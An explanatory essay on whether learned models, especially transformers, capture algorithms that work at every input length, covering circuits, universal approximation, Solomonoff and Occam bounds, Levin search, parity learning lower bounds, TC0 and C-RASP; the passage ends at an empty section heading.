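# Program induction and function approximation: can learned models capture an algorithm and apply it to inputs of any size?

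## Fitting a function and finding the program behind it

Program induction means inferring a procedure from examples of what it does. Function approximation is more modest. It means choosing a model's parameters so that its outputs match the correct ones on the inputs that matter, by whatever means. A model that has only matched its training examples and a model that has learned the rule behind them may agree on every example anyone has checked. They differ on new inputs, especially inputs much larger than those in training. For example, a model that fits the sums of three-digit numbers well may be useless on thousand-digit numbers, where the rule for addition still works.

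The distinction is hard to draw for neural networks. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Programmers don't write the rule themselves, and they can't simply read it from the trained weights.

### Three ways to add

Binary addition is a small example of the difference. The sum of two numbers with n binary digits (bits) each needs at most n + 1 bits.

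The crudest solution is a lookup table with one row for each pair of n-bit numbers. There are 2^(2n) pairs and each row holds n + 1 bits, so the table holds (n + 1) · 2^(2n) bits. It has only 65,536 rows for 8-bit numbers, but about 1.8 × 10^19 for 32-bit numbers, a common integer size in computers.

A circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of logic gates and wires with no loops, does far better. It can be built entirely from NAND gates, which output 0 when both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. Boaz Barak's textbook chapter *Syntactic sugar, and computing every function* (2019) gives 9n as a sufficient number of NAND gates for adding two n-bit numbers, or 288 gates for 32-bit numbers. So few gates are enough because every column of a sum works the same way, so copies of one small block of gates can handle all the columns.

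The third solution is the schoolbook method, which works through the columns from right to left, starting with a carry of 0. Each column has three bits, the two digits and the carry. The method writes 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise, and it carries 1 if at least two of them are 1. After the last column, it writes down the final carry. For 6 + 3, or 110 + 011 in binary, the right column gives 1 with no carry, the middle column gives 0 and carries 1, and the left column gives 0 and carries 1. Writing down the final carry gives 1001, which is 9.

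Three bits have eight combinations, so the rule inside this loop is itself a lookup table, of eight rows with two output bits each.

| Bits per number | Lookup table | Circuit | Rule inside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 bits | 36 gates | 16 bits |
| 8 | 589,824 bits | 72 gates | 16 bits |
| 32 | about 6 × 10^20 bits | 288 gates | 16 bits |
| 64 | about 2 × 10^40 bits | 576 gates | 16 bits |

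The loop also needs instructions for starting, moving and stopping, but their length does not depend on n either. Running time grows with n, and so does the space needed to store the numbers, which raises a separate problem for machines with finite memory.

The table, the circuit and the loop differ in size, but the more important difference is that only the loop works for numbers of every length n. A table for 8-bit numbers has no row for a 9-bit number, and a circuit with sixteen input wires has nowhere to attach a seventeenth, so neither gives any answer for longer numbers. Barak makes the same point about multiplication in *Loops and infinity*, where the schoolbook algorithm handles all lengths but each length needs its own circuit. The description "repeat this block n times" covers all the adding circuits, but that description is the loop. Computer scientists call a model of computation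 uniform when one description of the process serves inputs of any length, as the lecture notes *Computational models* explain.

A circuit can also simply encode a function's table. Barak proves in his chapter that every function from a fixed number of input bits to a fixed number of output bits has a circuit, and his general proof works by building the function's table into the circuit. For addition, which has 2n input bits and n + 1 output bits, this construction uses on the order of (n + 1) · 2^(2n) gates, about the size of the table itself. We can therefore learn little about whether something exploits structure from the fact that it is a circuit, but we can learn more from its number of gates. Much the same is true of neural networks.

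### Functions, algorithms and programs

A function assigns one output to each input, without specifying how to compute it. Addition, as a function, is the infinite list of all sums. An algorithm, in the informal definition of Barak's chapter *Defining computation*, is a set of instructions for computing an output from an input by a sequence of elementary steps. A program is an algorithm written in a language that some machine can run. An algorithm computes a function if following it gives the right output on every input. The 8-bit table therefore computes a different function from addition, a finite one that agrees with addition on the inputs it covers.

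Many programs can compute the same function. Another way to add is to raise the first number by one and lower the second by one until the second reaches zero. This works for all non-negative whole numbers, but on 32-bit numbers it can take about four billion steps, where the carry loop takes 32. The two programs give identical outputs, so it is impossible to tell from a list of answers, however long, which one produced them. Whether a network has learned the carry method is therefore a question about its internal computation, separate from whether it has learned addition.

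A finite set of examples determines even less, because it is only a fragment of a function. In the survey *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, Kant (2018) imagines that Alice shows Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81) and asks for the value at 10. Bob answers 100, but the formula x² + (x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 9) fits the same pairs and gives 135. More pairs would rule out that formula and leave infinitely many others that fit. Kant asks when Alice can be sure that Bob has the rule and not a close approximation, and suggests testing much larger numbers, such as 6.022 × 10^23. This is good practice, and researchers test models on inputs longer than any in training for the same reason, but passing such tests never proves that a learner has the rule. The learner also needs a preference among the programs that fit, usually for short ones. Learning theory addresses how many examples it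 then needs.

### What universal approximation guarantees

The universal approximation theorem, first proved in the late 1980s, is a famous guarantee about neural networks that seems relevant here. It concerns a very simple network with one hidden layer of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed curve, called the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs.

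Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* gives a precise version. Let the activation function be continuous and not a polynomial. Choose a continuous target function f, a compact region K (in ordinary space, a region of bounded size that includes its own edges) and an error ε > 0. Then, with enough units, there is a network g such that

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

The region K and the allowed error are chosen first, and the network g is then chosen to fit them, so g may be useless just outside K. For a larger region the theorem supplies another network, just as there is a circuit for each input length n but no single circuit for all n. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) frames the result through sequences of functions whose worst error shrinks to zero on each compact set, and no single function in such a sequence has to be accurate everywhere. The number of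 inputs is also fixed in advance, so enlarging K can bring in larger numbers but not longer strings of digits.

Van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, points out that the usual theorems allow errors outside the region to grow exponentially, or faster, with the size of the input. A network cannot uniformly approximate even sin x or e^x over the whole number line unless its activation function is tailored to them. Van Nuland does prove that, for a wide class of activation functions, one hidden layer is enough to uniformly approximate, over all inputs, any continuous function that fades to zero as its inputs grow, but this result does not cover addition.

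A network that uses ReLU, a common activation function that returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, computes a function made of linear pieces. Xu and colleagues, in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), found that beyond the training range the network's predictions become linear almost immediately along any line from the origin. Such a network can fit x² closely between −1 and 4 but diverge from it soon after x passes 4. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that neither ReLU networks nor networks with the S-shaped tanh activation can continue a repeating pattern indefinitely. Parity is such a pattern because the answer alternates between even and odd as a count rises, so a ReLU network that receives the count as a single number must eventually give wrong answers.

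Extrapolating in a straight line is sometimes correct, though. Two ReLU units can add any two real numbers a and b exactly, since ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) equals a + b. Training can also find such solutions, and *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) notes that ReLU networks learn linear targets when the training data are varied enough. The difficulty of addition therefore depends on how the numbers are represented, since a network that receives strings of digits instead of two magnitudes has to compute carries.

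Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model is right outside its training data only when it computes something structurally equivalent to the mechanism behind the data. This is too strong if "structurally equivalent" means the same procedure, because the counting program and the carry loop agree on every sum. If it means the same relation between inputs and outputs, the claim is correct but close to a definition. Their measurements are more informative. When they fitted x² with ReLU networks of twelve hidden units, going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends the network used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data put the bends in better places, but the fitted curve was still made of straight segments.

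The theorem also doesn't limit how many units the network needs. For an arbitrary target, that number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Furman likens the constructions in the proofs to a continuous lookup table. Structured targets need fewer units. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) shows that if a non-recursive algorithm computes a continuous function of inputs between 0 and 1 to a given accuracy, a network with a suitable activation function can match it using roughly as many neurons as the algorithm has gates. In the addition example, this reduces the network from the size of the table to roughly the size of the circuit. The result doesn't cover the loop, because the inputs are still bounded and the algorithm can't call itself.

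### How a transformer computes

Current language models use a more elaborate network, the transformer. It reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. A token can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a group of digits. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and keeps one vector for each position in the sequence. The way numbers are split into tokens matters for arithmetic because the tokens can fail to line up with the columns of a sum, as when 48213 is split into 482 and 13.

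A transformer layer updates all the vectors once, in two stages. First, attention brings information into each vector from other positions. Then a small network, the same one at every position, transforms each vector separately. The model has a fixed number of layers, so one pass makes the same number of successive updates whether the input has ten digits or ten thousand.

In attention, each position scores every position it has access to, converts the scores into non-negative weights that sum to one, and receives the weighted average of what those positions hold. Kant describes this as relaxing a discrete choice into a continuous one. To work out the fifth digit of a sum, for instance, a model would ideally put nearly all the weight on the two digits in the fifth column and on whichever position holds the carry.

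Gradient descent sets the model's weights, starting from random values. A loss function measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a batch of training examples, and calculus gives the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the loss fastest. The training procedure takes a small step in that direction, then repeats the process many thousands of times. The loss measures errors only on the training data, so the model's behavior on other inputs is a by-product of fitting that data.

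Chain of thought is intermediate text that a language model generates before its answer. The model generates one token at a time and takes the text so far as input, so each extra token adds another pass through the layers, and the text serves as working memory. For a long sum, the model might write the digit and carry for each column in turn.

The transformer is hard to classify alongside the three adders. It applies the same weights at every position, so unlike a circuit it accepts inputs of different lengths, up to some limit. But its fixed stack of layers has no loop within a single pass. Chain of thought adds a loop outside the pass by running the stack again for each token.

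### Explicit and latent programs

The literature uses "program induction" in two nearly contradictory ways. Kant imagines two black boxes that learn from examples, and uses "program synthesis" for the one that outputs a program for inspection and "program induction" for the one that only returns answers to queries, using operations nobody can see. *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020), a master's thesis from Amsterdam, traces an older usage to the field of inductive programming. There, "induction" means generating an actual program from incomplete information such as examples, as opposed to deducing it from a full specification. Furman adds to the confusion by using "program synthesis" for what happens inside a network's weights, which is induction in Kant's sense.

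Program induction here means inferring from examples a procedure that generates them, whatever form the procedure takes. An explicit program is code that the learner writes and a separate interpreter runs. A latent program is a procedure that a network carries out through its weights without writing it down. *Task Agnostic Architecture for Algorithm Induction via Implicit Composition* (Sindhi and Budvytis, 2024) treats where a procedure runs as a separate question. It is right to do so because some cases are mixed. For example, a language model can write code and then work through it token by token without an interpreter. The paper gives the example of ChatGPT imitating a Python interpreter, though at that time ChatGPT made mistakes that a real interpreter would not.

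What counts as a latent program is less clear. Every network runs as code on some computer, so every network contains one in a trivial sense. Furman replies that the interesting claim is about what training adds. The architecture is like a blank grid of logic components, and the learned weights configure it into a particular device. On this account, a latent program is a computation made of simple pieces that each take in only a few inputs. This restriction is meant to exclude lookup tables, in which a single piece takes in the whole input. The definition probably needs a second condition, because the disguised table described above is also made of small gates. The carry circuit differs from that table in its compactness, which is a matter of degree.

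### Three claims about a model that adds

Someone who asserts that a model "can" add numbers of any length may have any of three claims in mind.

One claim is that the model can represent the algorithm, meaning that some setting of its weights would carry it out. A mathematician can prove this by constructing the weights by hand, without training the model.

Another claim is that training finds such a setting. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about the limits of AI, correctly objects to arguments from universal approximation because the theorem shows only that good parameters exist, leaving open whether gradient-based training on finite data will ever reach them. Sindhi and Budvytis likewise separate showing that weights can encode a program from showing that a network can learn it from examples. This gap doesn't prove that training will fail, and whether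 it succeeds is a question for learning theory and experiment.

The remaining claim is that the model executes the algorithm reliably on large inputs. A system can have the right algorithm and still make mistakes, as people do in long sums. Sindhi and Budvytis recall an early network that added nine-digit numbers with 99 percent accuracy, and remark that it was hard to tell whether it had a correct addition algorithm. If it did, and it made independent errors at a constant rate in each column, it would get about 99.9 percent of columns right. It would then get 98 percent of eighteen-digit sums right, but only about a third of thousand-digit sums.

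Poor results on very long inputs are therefore ambiguous, because a model that never learned the procedure and one that learned it but makes occasional errors will both fail there. How accuracy declines with length helps to tell them apart. If a model makes errors at a constant rate per column, its accuracy falls gradually as the number of columns grows. If that early network had collapsed at ten digits, just one more than it was known to handle, such errors could not have been the cause.

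## Theory: why short programs need few examples, and what finding them costs

Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, as with the number pairs that Alice showed Bob. Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that the task has no definite answer until the learner also has a prior and an input distribution. The prior gives each program a weight before any data arrive, and the input distribution specifies the inputs on which the learned program has to be right.

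### Weighing programs by length

Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known prior in the 1960s. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), so every extra bit halves it. The weight of a string of bits x is then

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* equivalently describes M(x) as the probability that a universal machine, which can run any program, prints something beginning with x when coin flips determine the bits of its program. To find the probability that a given bit comes next, the learner divides M of the string with that bit added by M(x), as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out.

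This predictor needs little data when a short program generates the sequence. If that program is 100 bits long, it alone contributes 2^(−100) to the weight of everything observed so far, so the weight can never fall below that. Whenever the predictor predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so the weight of the observed sequence at least halves. This can happen at most 100 times, so the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes on an infinite sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves an error bound that is also proportional to program length, and notes that a shorter program for the same sequence would tighten it, though no algorithm can always find the shortest one. For random sequences, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever some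 program can compute those probabilities.

No computer can carry out this method, because computing M(x) requires knowing which programs ever print x, and no general procedure can distinguish a program that never will from one that is just slow. A computer can run more programs for longer and add up the weights of those that print x. The total rises towards M(x), but there is no general way to calculate how far away it still is. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) reports that Solomonoff later showed that any predictor with the same guarantee is also uncomputable.

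The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Defenders of the method reply that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations do not always converge. In practice, it is simpler to fix one language, limit running time, and ask how many examples are enough.

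### The Occam bound

Suppose that the correct program has L symbols from an alphabet Σ, which contains |Σ| symbols. The learner receives m examples drawn independently from some distribution, tries programs in order of length and returns the first that fits them all. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give a proof, built on classical results from the 1980s, that with probability at least 1 − δ

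error ≤ [L log|Σ| + log(2L²/δ)] / m.

The logarithms are natural ones, and "error" means the chance of a wrong answer on a new input from the same distribution.

The proof bounds the probability that a bad program passes all m examples. A program that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs passes one random example with probability 1 − ε, and passes all m with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |Σ|^ℓ programs of length ℓ, so the chance that any of them with an error above ε passes all m examples is at most |Σ|^ℓ · e^(−εm). The proof allows each length ℓ a failure probability of 6δ/(π²ℓ²), because these add up to δ over all lengths. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for ε gives [ℓ log|Σ| + log(π²ℓ²/6δ)]/m. The learner's program is no longer than L, and π²/6 is less than 2, so the bound follows.

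For a program of 100 characters drawn from the 128 in ASCII, L log|Σ| is about 485. With δ = 0.05 the other term is about 13, so the error is at most 498/m. About 5,000 examples guarantee an error below 10 percent, and about 50,000 guarantee one below 1 percent. Each extra character in the program adds about 485 to the number of examples needed for the 1 percent guarantee.

The formula does not depend on the length of the inputs. The Python function `lambda x:x.count('1')%2` computes the parity of a string of bits in 23 characters, so by the formula about 12,200 examples bring the error below 1 percent, whether the strings have ten bits or ten thousand. For a learner that chooses among lookup tables, the formula gives a far larger number of examples. There are 2^(2^32) tables that give a one-bit answer to every 32-bit input, and the natural logarithm of that number, about 3 billion, replaces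 the 485.

"Few" is relative here, since the bound for the 100-character program gives no guarantee until m passes 498. But the bound gives a sufficient number of examples, and a learner may need far fewer. Singhal and colleagues' system recovered several rules from 200.

### Average error and unlimited length

The bound covers average error on inputs from the training distribution, so if every training input has ten digits, it doesn't apply to inputs with eleven. A preference for short programs often helps, since a program that treats long inputs differently usually needs extra code. But in a language with 32-bit integers, "a + b" is shorter than any program that adds numbers of unlimited size. A learner trained only on sums below 2^32 will choose "a + b", which wraps around to zero when the sum reaches 2^32.

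A program can have a serious fault even if its average error is tiny. For example, a binary adder that loses any carry after it has travelled through 20 columns in a row would get only about three in a million sums of random 32-bit numbers wrong, because such long carries are rare. With random million-bit numbers, it would get about a fifth of the sums wrong, because a long carry has many more places to start.

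Guaranteeing correctness at every length needs a different argument, which *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) provides. Its learner sees every input up to some length N and returns the simplest rule that fits. Suppose that any two different rules, both at least as simple as the true one, disagree on some input of length N or less. Then every wrong rule that the learner might have preferred fails on an input it has seen, so it returns the true rule, which is correct at all lengths. If two such rules agree on every input up to length N, no learner can tell them apart from those inputs.

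A finite automaton reads a string once from left to right and remembers only which of c states it is in. Chen and colleagues show that its answers on all strings of length up to N = 2c − 2 determine its answers on strings of every length. Parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", so the seven strings of up to two bits, counting the empty string, are enough.

The number of strings of up to N bits grows quickly with the number of states. For a 20-state automaton, N is 38 and there are about 550 billion such strings. By the counting argument behind the Occam bound, about 13,700 random examples are enough to bring the average error for 20-state automata below 1 percent. Needing few examples and being right at every length must therefore be proved separately.

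Context-free grammars describe nested structures such as balanced brackets. Chen and colleagues prove that for each size of grammar, some length of example is sufficient for learning, but no algorithm can compute an upper limit on that length. If one could, it would be possible to decide whether two grammars describe the same language by comparing them on all strings up to that limit, and this problem is known to be undecidable. The learner does reach the right grammar eventually, as E. Mark Gold's 1967 work implies, but it can't tell when it has. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove a similar result for C-RASP, a small counting language that models what transformers can learn. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives sample bounds for restricted versions of C-RASP.

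### The price of search

The Occam bound assumes that the learner has found the shortest program that fits, but doesn't account for the time needed to find it. Trying all programs in order of length takes about |Σ|^L trials to find a program of L characters from an alphabet Σ. For ten ASCII characters, that is 1.2 × 10^21 programs, which would take roughly 37,000 years at a billion programs per second. For 100 characters, it is about 5 × 10^210 programs. Each program also needs a time limit, because some never stop.

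Leonid Levin found a systematic way to set those time limits. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes Levin search as running all programs in parallel, with each program p getting a share 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computing time. If p needs t steps, including checking its answer, it finishes within 2^(ℓ(p)) · t steps overall. An ordinary computer can run the programs in turn instead, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) shows. It runs every sufficiently short program for its share of a total time budget, then doubles the budget and starts again.

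Levin search thus favours the program with the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ t, which *Algorithmic Information Theory* calls time-bounded Levin complexity. One extra bit of length counts as much as doubling the running time. On 32-bit numbers, the two addition programs from the previous section need up to about four billion steps (counting up one at a time) and 32 steps (the carry loop), a ratio of 2^27. On the hardest examples, the search therefore reaches the carry loop first unless that program is more than 27 bits longer, or about four ASCII characters. On small numbers, counting takes few steps, so the carry loop's advantage shrinks. A learner that uses this search could therefore settle on a different algorithm depending on how large its examples are.

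The method needs a quick way to check answers. In program induction, the learner can run each candidate on the examples, but this checks only that the program fits them. Hutter's own algorithm searches for proofs that a program is correct. Ignoring an enormous additive constant and the time spent computing time bounds, it takes at most five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves the problem. But it requires a formal specification of the problem, which a list of examples doesn't provide.

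Levin search also takes time exponential in the length of the program. A 100-character ASCII program has 700 bits, so the search multiplies its running time by 2^700.

### Why gradient training can miss a short rule

Gradient descent adjusts weights step by step without enumerating programs, so it avoids the exponential search, but it may need far more data to learn some short rules. The standard example is a version of parity in which the answer is 1 if a hidden set of k of the n input bits contains an odd number of 1s. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets.

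In principle, very few examples are enough to identify the set. Any wrong set gives the right answer on half of all inputs, so 49 random examples eliminate every wrong set with a probability of at least 95 percent. A faster method uses a little over a hundred random examples. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and that many will usually include enough independent equations to solve for the hidden set by elimination. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that this takes polynomial time. However, the method depends on correct labels, and *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) calls it extremely brittle to noise.

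Learning is much harder when the learner can see only averages. In the statistical-query model, introduced by Michael Kearns, the learner chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives its average over the whole distribution, accurate only to within a tolerance τ. The learner never sees individual examples.

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of a query's correlations with all the parities therefore add up to at most one, just as the squares of a vector's components add up to its squared length. This means at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of τ or more with any one query. If the hidden parity isn't one of them, the learner may get the same answer as it would if the labels were coin flips, so each query tests at most about 1/τ² candidates. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022)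 expresses the result as T/τ² ≥ Ω(n^k) for T queries, where Ω means "at least a constant times" and k is held fixed while n grows. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query tests at most 10,000 sets, so finding ten positions among 100 takes on the order of a billion queries.

This matters for neural networks because a gradient is also an average over examples, though the match is not perfect. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) notes that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches, is technically not a statistical-query method, although a noisy variant is. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* adds that gradient descent can learn parities if the gradients are accurate enough and the network has a very particular design. The barrier thus depends on how much information the gradients carry, and parity is easy for a learner that can look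 at single examples. Noise alone doesn't explain the barrier, since *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* presents a class of functions that can be learned from noisy examples but not from statistical queries.

Singhal and colleagues prove a lower bound for a simplified form of gradient training. At each step their learner draws a fresh batch of examples and updates a single weight. All it receives from each example is that weight's gradient, rounded to b bits. The inputs are uniformly random, and for every possible hidden set the learner must reach an error of at most 1/4 with probability at least 5/6. The number q of examples then satisfies

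q ≥ Ω(√C(n,k) / 2^b),

where C(n,k) is the number of possible sets.

The square root comes from translating each rounded gradient into statistical queries. Training on q examples corresponds to about q · 2^b queries, each with a tolerance τ of about 1/√(q · 2^b). A learner that succeeds can also distinguish parity labels from coin flips with one more query, because its answers match parity labels at least three quarters of the time and coin flips only half the time. Distinguishing them requires the number of queries times 1/τ² to be at least of order C(n,k). Both the number of queries and 1/τ² are about q · 2^b, so (q · 2^b)² must be at least of order C(n,k).

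The number of bits matters a great deal. The table shows the bound for n = 100, with the unknown constant set to one, and the number of random examples that are enough in principle to identify the set.

| Hidden positions | Enough in principle | Bound, b = 1 | Bound, b = 8 | Bound, b = 16 | Bound, b = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 49 | 2.1 million | 16,000 | 63 | below 1 |
| 50 of 100 | 101 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 4.8 billion | 74,000 |

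The bound weakens because a gradient with many bits could, in principle, carry a whole example, and a learner with whole examples could solve the equations. For ten positions, the bound is close to useless at 16 bits, a common precision for training. Real training also updates all the weights at once, which gives the learner much more information. So the theorem alone can't explain why Singhal and colleagues' network stayed at chance after training on 100,000 examples of the ten-position task. It does show that gradients may not lead to a program even when the program has a short description.

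The argument also depends on having many possible sets. If the task is always the parity of the whole string, then k = n and there is only one candidate set, so the bound is trivial and cannot explain any failure by a transformer on that task.

### Choosing the questions and the prior

A learner that can choose its inputs and ask for the answers may need far fewer examples than one that receives them at random. Suppose the rule is "is x at least t?" for some unknown whole number t between one and a million. After about 300 random examples, the learner has a 95 percent chance of an error below 1 percent. If it instead always asks about the middle of the remaining range, it finds t exactly in 20 questions. Choosing inputs helps little on parity, because the answer to a random input already provides a full bit of information.

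Chan and Cotterell turn this into a theorem about programs. Their learner draws a set S of N inputs from the input distribution without knowing the answers, and treats programs that agree on all of S as one class. It asks about inputs in S, discards the classes that give a wrong answer, and stops when one class holds more than half of the remaining weight. Let p be the initial weight of the correct class, at most one half, and suppose that every answer carries at least γ bits, meaning that no answer had a probability above 2^(−γ) beforehand. The learner then stops after at most

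(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p)) + 1

questions, with the first term rounded down. The proof is short. Each answer removes enough competing weight to multiply the correct class's share by at least 2^γ, and once that share passes one half the process has ended.

If the correct class starts with a weight of 2^(−20), about one in a million, and each answer carries one bit, the limit is 20 questions. If the learner is instead 90 percent sure of each answer in advance, γ is 0.15 and the limit rises to 125. The theorem holds for any way of choosing questions from S, but poor questions make γ small.

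The number of questions doesn't depend on how accurate the final program has to be. Accuracy depends on the size of S, through a version of the Occam bound in which the prior replaces program length. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program f that agrees with the target on all of S has

error ≤ [log(1/p₀(f)) + log(1/δ)] / N,

where p₀(f) is the weight of f in the prior. For a weight of 2^(−20) and δ = 0.05, an error below 1 percent requires about 1,700 inputs in S. The learner needs answers for only 20 of them. A learner without the freedom to choose would need answers for all 1,700.

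A good prior also makes the search faster. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* presents a version of Levin search that replaces 2^(−ℓ(p)) with an arbitrary prior, so that more likely programs get more time. Singhal and colleagues make a similar point about sampling programs from a language model. If p now denotes the probability that a sample is good enough, the search needs about 1/p samples instead of |Σ|^L. The table compares a uniform prior over all 100-character ASCII strings with two better priors, again with δ = 0.05.

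| Prior weight of the correct program | Random examples for 1% error | Questions at one bit each | Average samples until it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−700), even spread | 48,800 | 700 | 5 × 10^210 |
| 2^(−20) | 1,700 | 20 | 1 million |
| 2^(−10) | 1,000 | 10 | 1,024 |

The numbers of examples and questions grow with the logarithm of 1/p, while the number of samples grows with 1/p itself. A better prior that raises p from 2^(−700) to 2^(−20) therefore cuts the number of examples and questions by a factor of about 30 and makes an impossible search feasible.

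The prior can also mislead. In Chan and Cotterell's theorem, the learner returns a wrong class exactly when some class with more initial weight than the correct one fits every answer it has received. They found this to be common in practice, because the language models they used as priors put too much weight on the programs they rated most probable. Since the weights add up to one, giving more to familiar programs leaves less for unusual ones. If the language model would almost never write the correct program, the search can be as hopeless as enumeration.

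## Theory: which algorithms a transformer can learn for every input length

The learners in the previous section search through programs, while training a transformer searches only through settings of its weights. This raises two new questions. Which algorithms can a transformer carry out at every input length with a single setting of its weights? And would a learner that has seen only short inputs choose such a setting?

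### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, where depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Like one pass through a transformer, these circuits take a fixed number of successive steps at every input length. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n. The circuits may use majority gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 when more than half of them are 1. Each input length has its own circuit, but *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) explains that, under the usual definition, a single program with memory logarithmic in n must be able to construct them all.

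In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that transformers with logarithmic precision lie in TC0. Such transformers use numbers with on the order of log n bits, about enough to count to n. Each layer multiplies, divides and exponentiates these numbers and sums as many as n of them, and constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do all of this. Stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute this limit to the transformer's design, which processes all positions in parallel, and they expect any equally parallel architecture to have a similar limit.

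Some simple-sounding tasks probably lie outside TC0, though this rests on standard conjectures about circuits. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*: working out whether a nested formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs is true, and tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements.

Parity and addition are both in TC0. A circuit for parity can check separately, for each odd number k up to the input length, whether the input has exactly k ones, and output 1 if any check succeeds. For addition, a carry enters a column exactly when some column to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one 1, so a circuit can work out all the carries at once instead of passing them along. The TC0 limit therefore can't explain why transformers trained on short sums or short strings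 of bits often fail on longer ones. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a whole set of standard test tasks, which all lie in TC0 but vary a great deal in length generalisation.

### How chain of thought adds a loop

Chain of thought removes the TC0 limit on what a transformer can represent. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, has a finite set of internal states and a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Its next step depends only on its state and the symbol under the head. A transformer can imitate it by writing a short record of each step, with the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. To write the next record, it has to recover the current state, the head's position and the latest symbol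 in that cell from the text so far. A fixed number of layers can do this in one pass, and the transformer repeats the pass for each token it generates.

With enough room to write, a transformer can represent any computation that a Turing machine can perform. Kraus and colleagues cite a series of proofs of this, the earliest from 2019, and note that most concern only what a transformer can express. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

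### Programs made of counts

Researchers study which algorithms transformers learn by using small programming languages whose instructions match what attention does. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed the first of these, RASP, in 2021. Yang and Chiang introduced C-RASP, a variant based on counting, in 2024.

A C-RASP program is a fixed list of lines that applies to inputs of every length. Each line computes a value at every position of the input from the symbols up to that position. A line can test the current symbol, combine true-or-false values, count the positions so far at which an earlier line is true, add or subtract counts, and compare them. C-RASP has no loops and no instruction for fetching the symbol at an arbitrary address.

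The following program, a smaller version of one by Yang and colleagues, accepts strings of matched brackets nested at most two levels deep.

1. height = number of "(" so far, minus number of ")" so far
2. fault = height is below 0 or above 2
3. faults = number of positions so far with a fault
4. accept = height is 0 and faults is 0

The answer is the value of the last line at the last position. On the string)(() the program computes these values:

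| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| height | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| fault | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| faults | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| accept | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so a program that compared only the totals would accept it. This program rejects it because the third symbol is a closing bracket with no earlier opening bracket left to match. The heights for (())() are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 and there are no faults, so the program accepts it.

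Attention can do this counting by averaging. If position i gives equal weight to all i positions so far, and each "(" contributes 1 and each ")" contributes −1, the average is the height divided by i. To compare the height with 2, the network also needs the value 2/i, which it can compute from a special marker at the start of the text, because that marker receives 1/i of the weight. Line 3 counts the results of line 2, which themselves depend on counts, so the program needs two layers of counting.

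### Short programs and longer inputs

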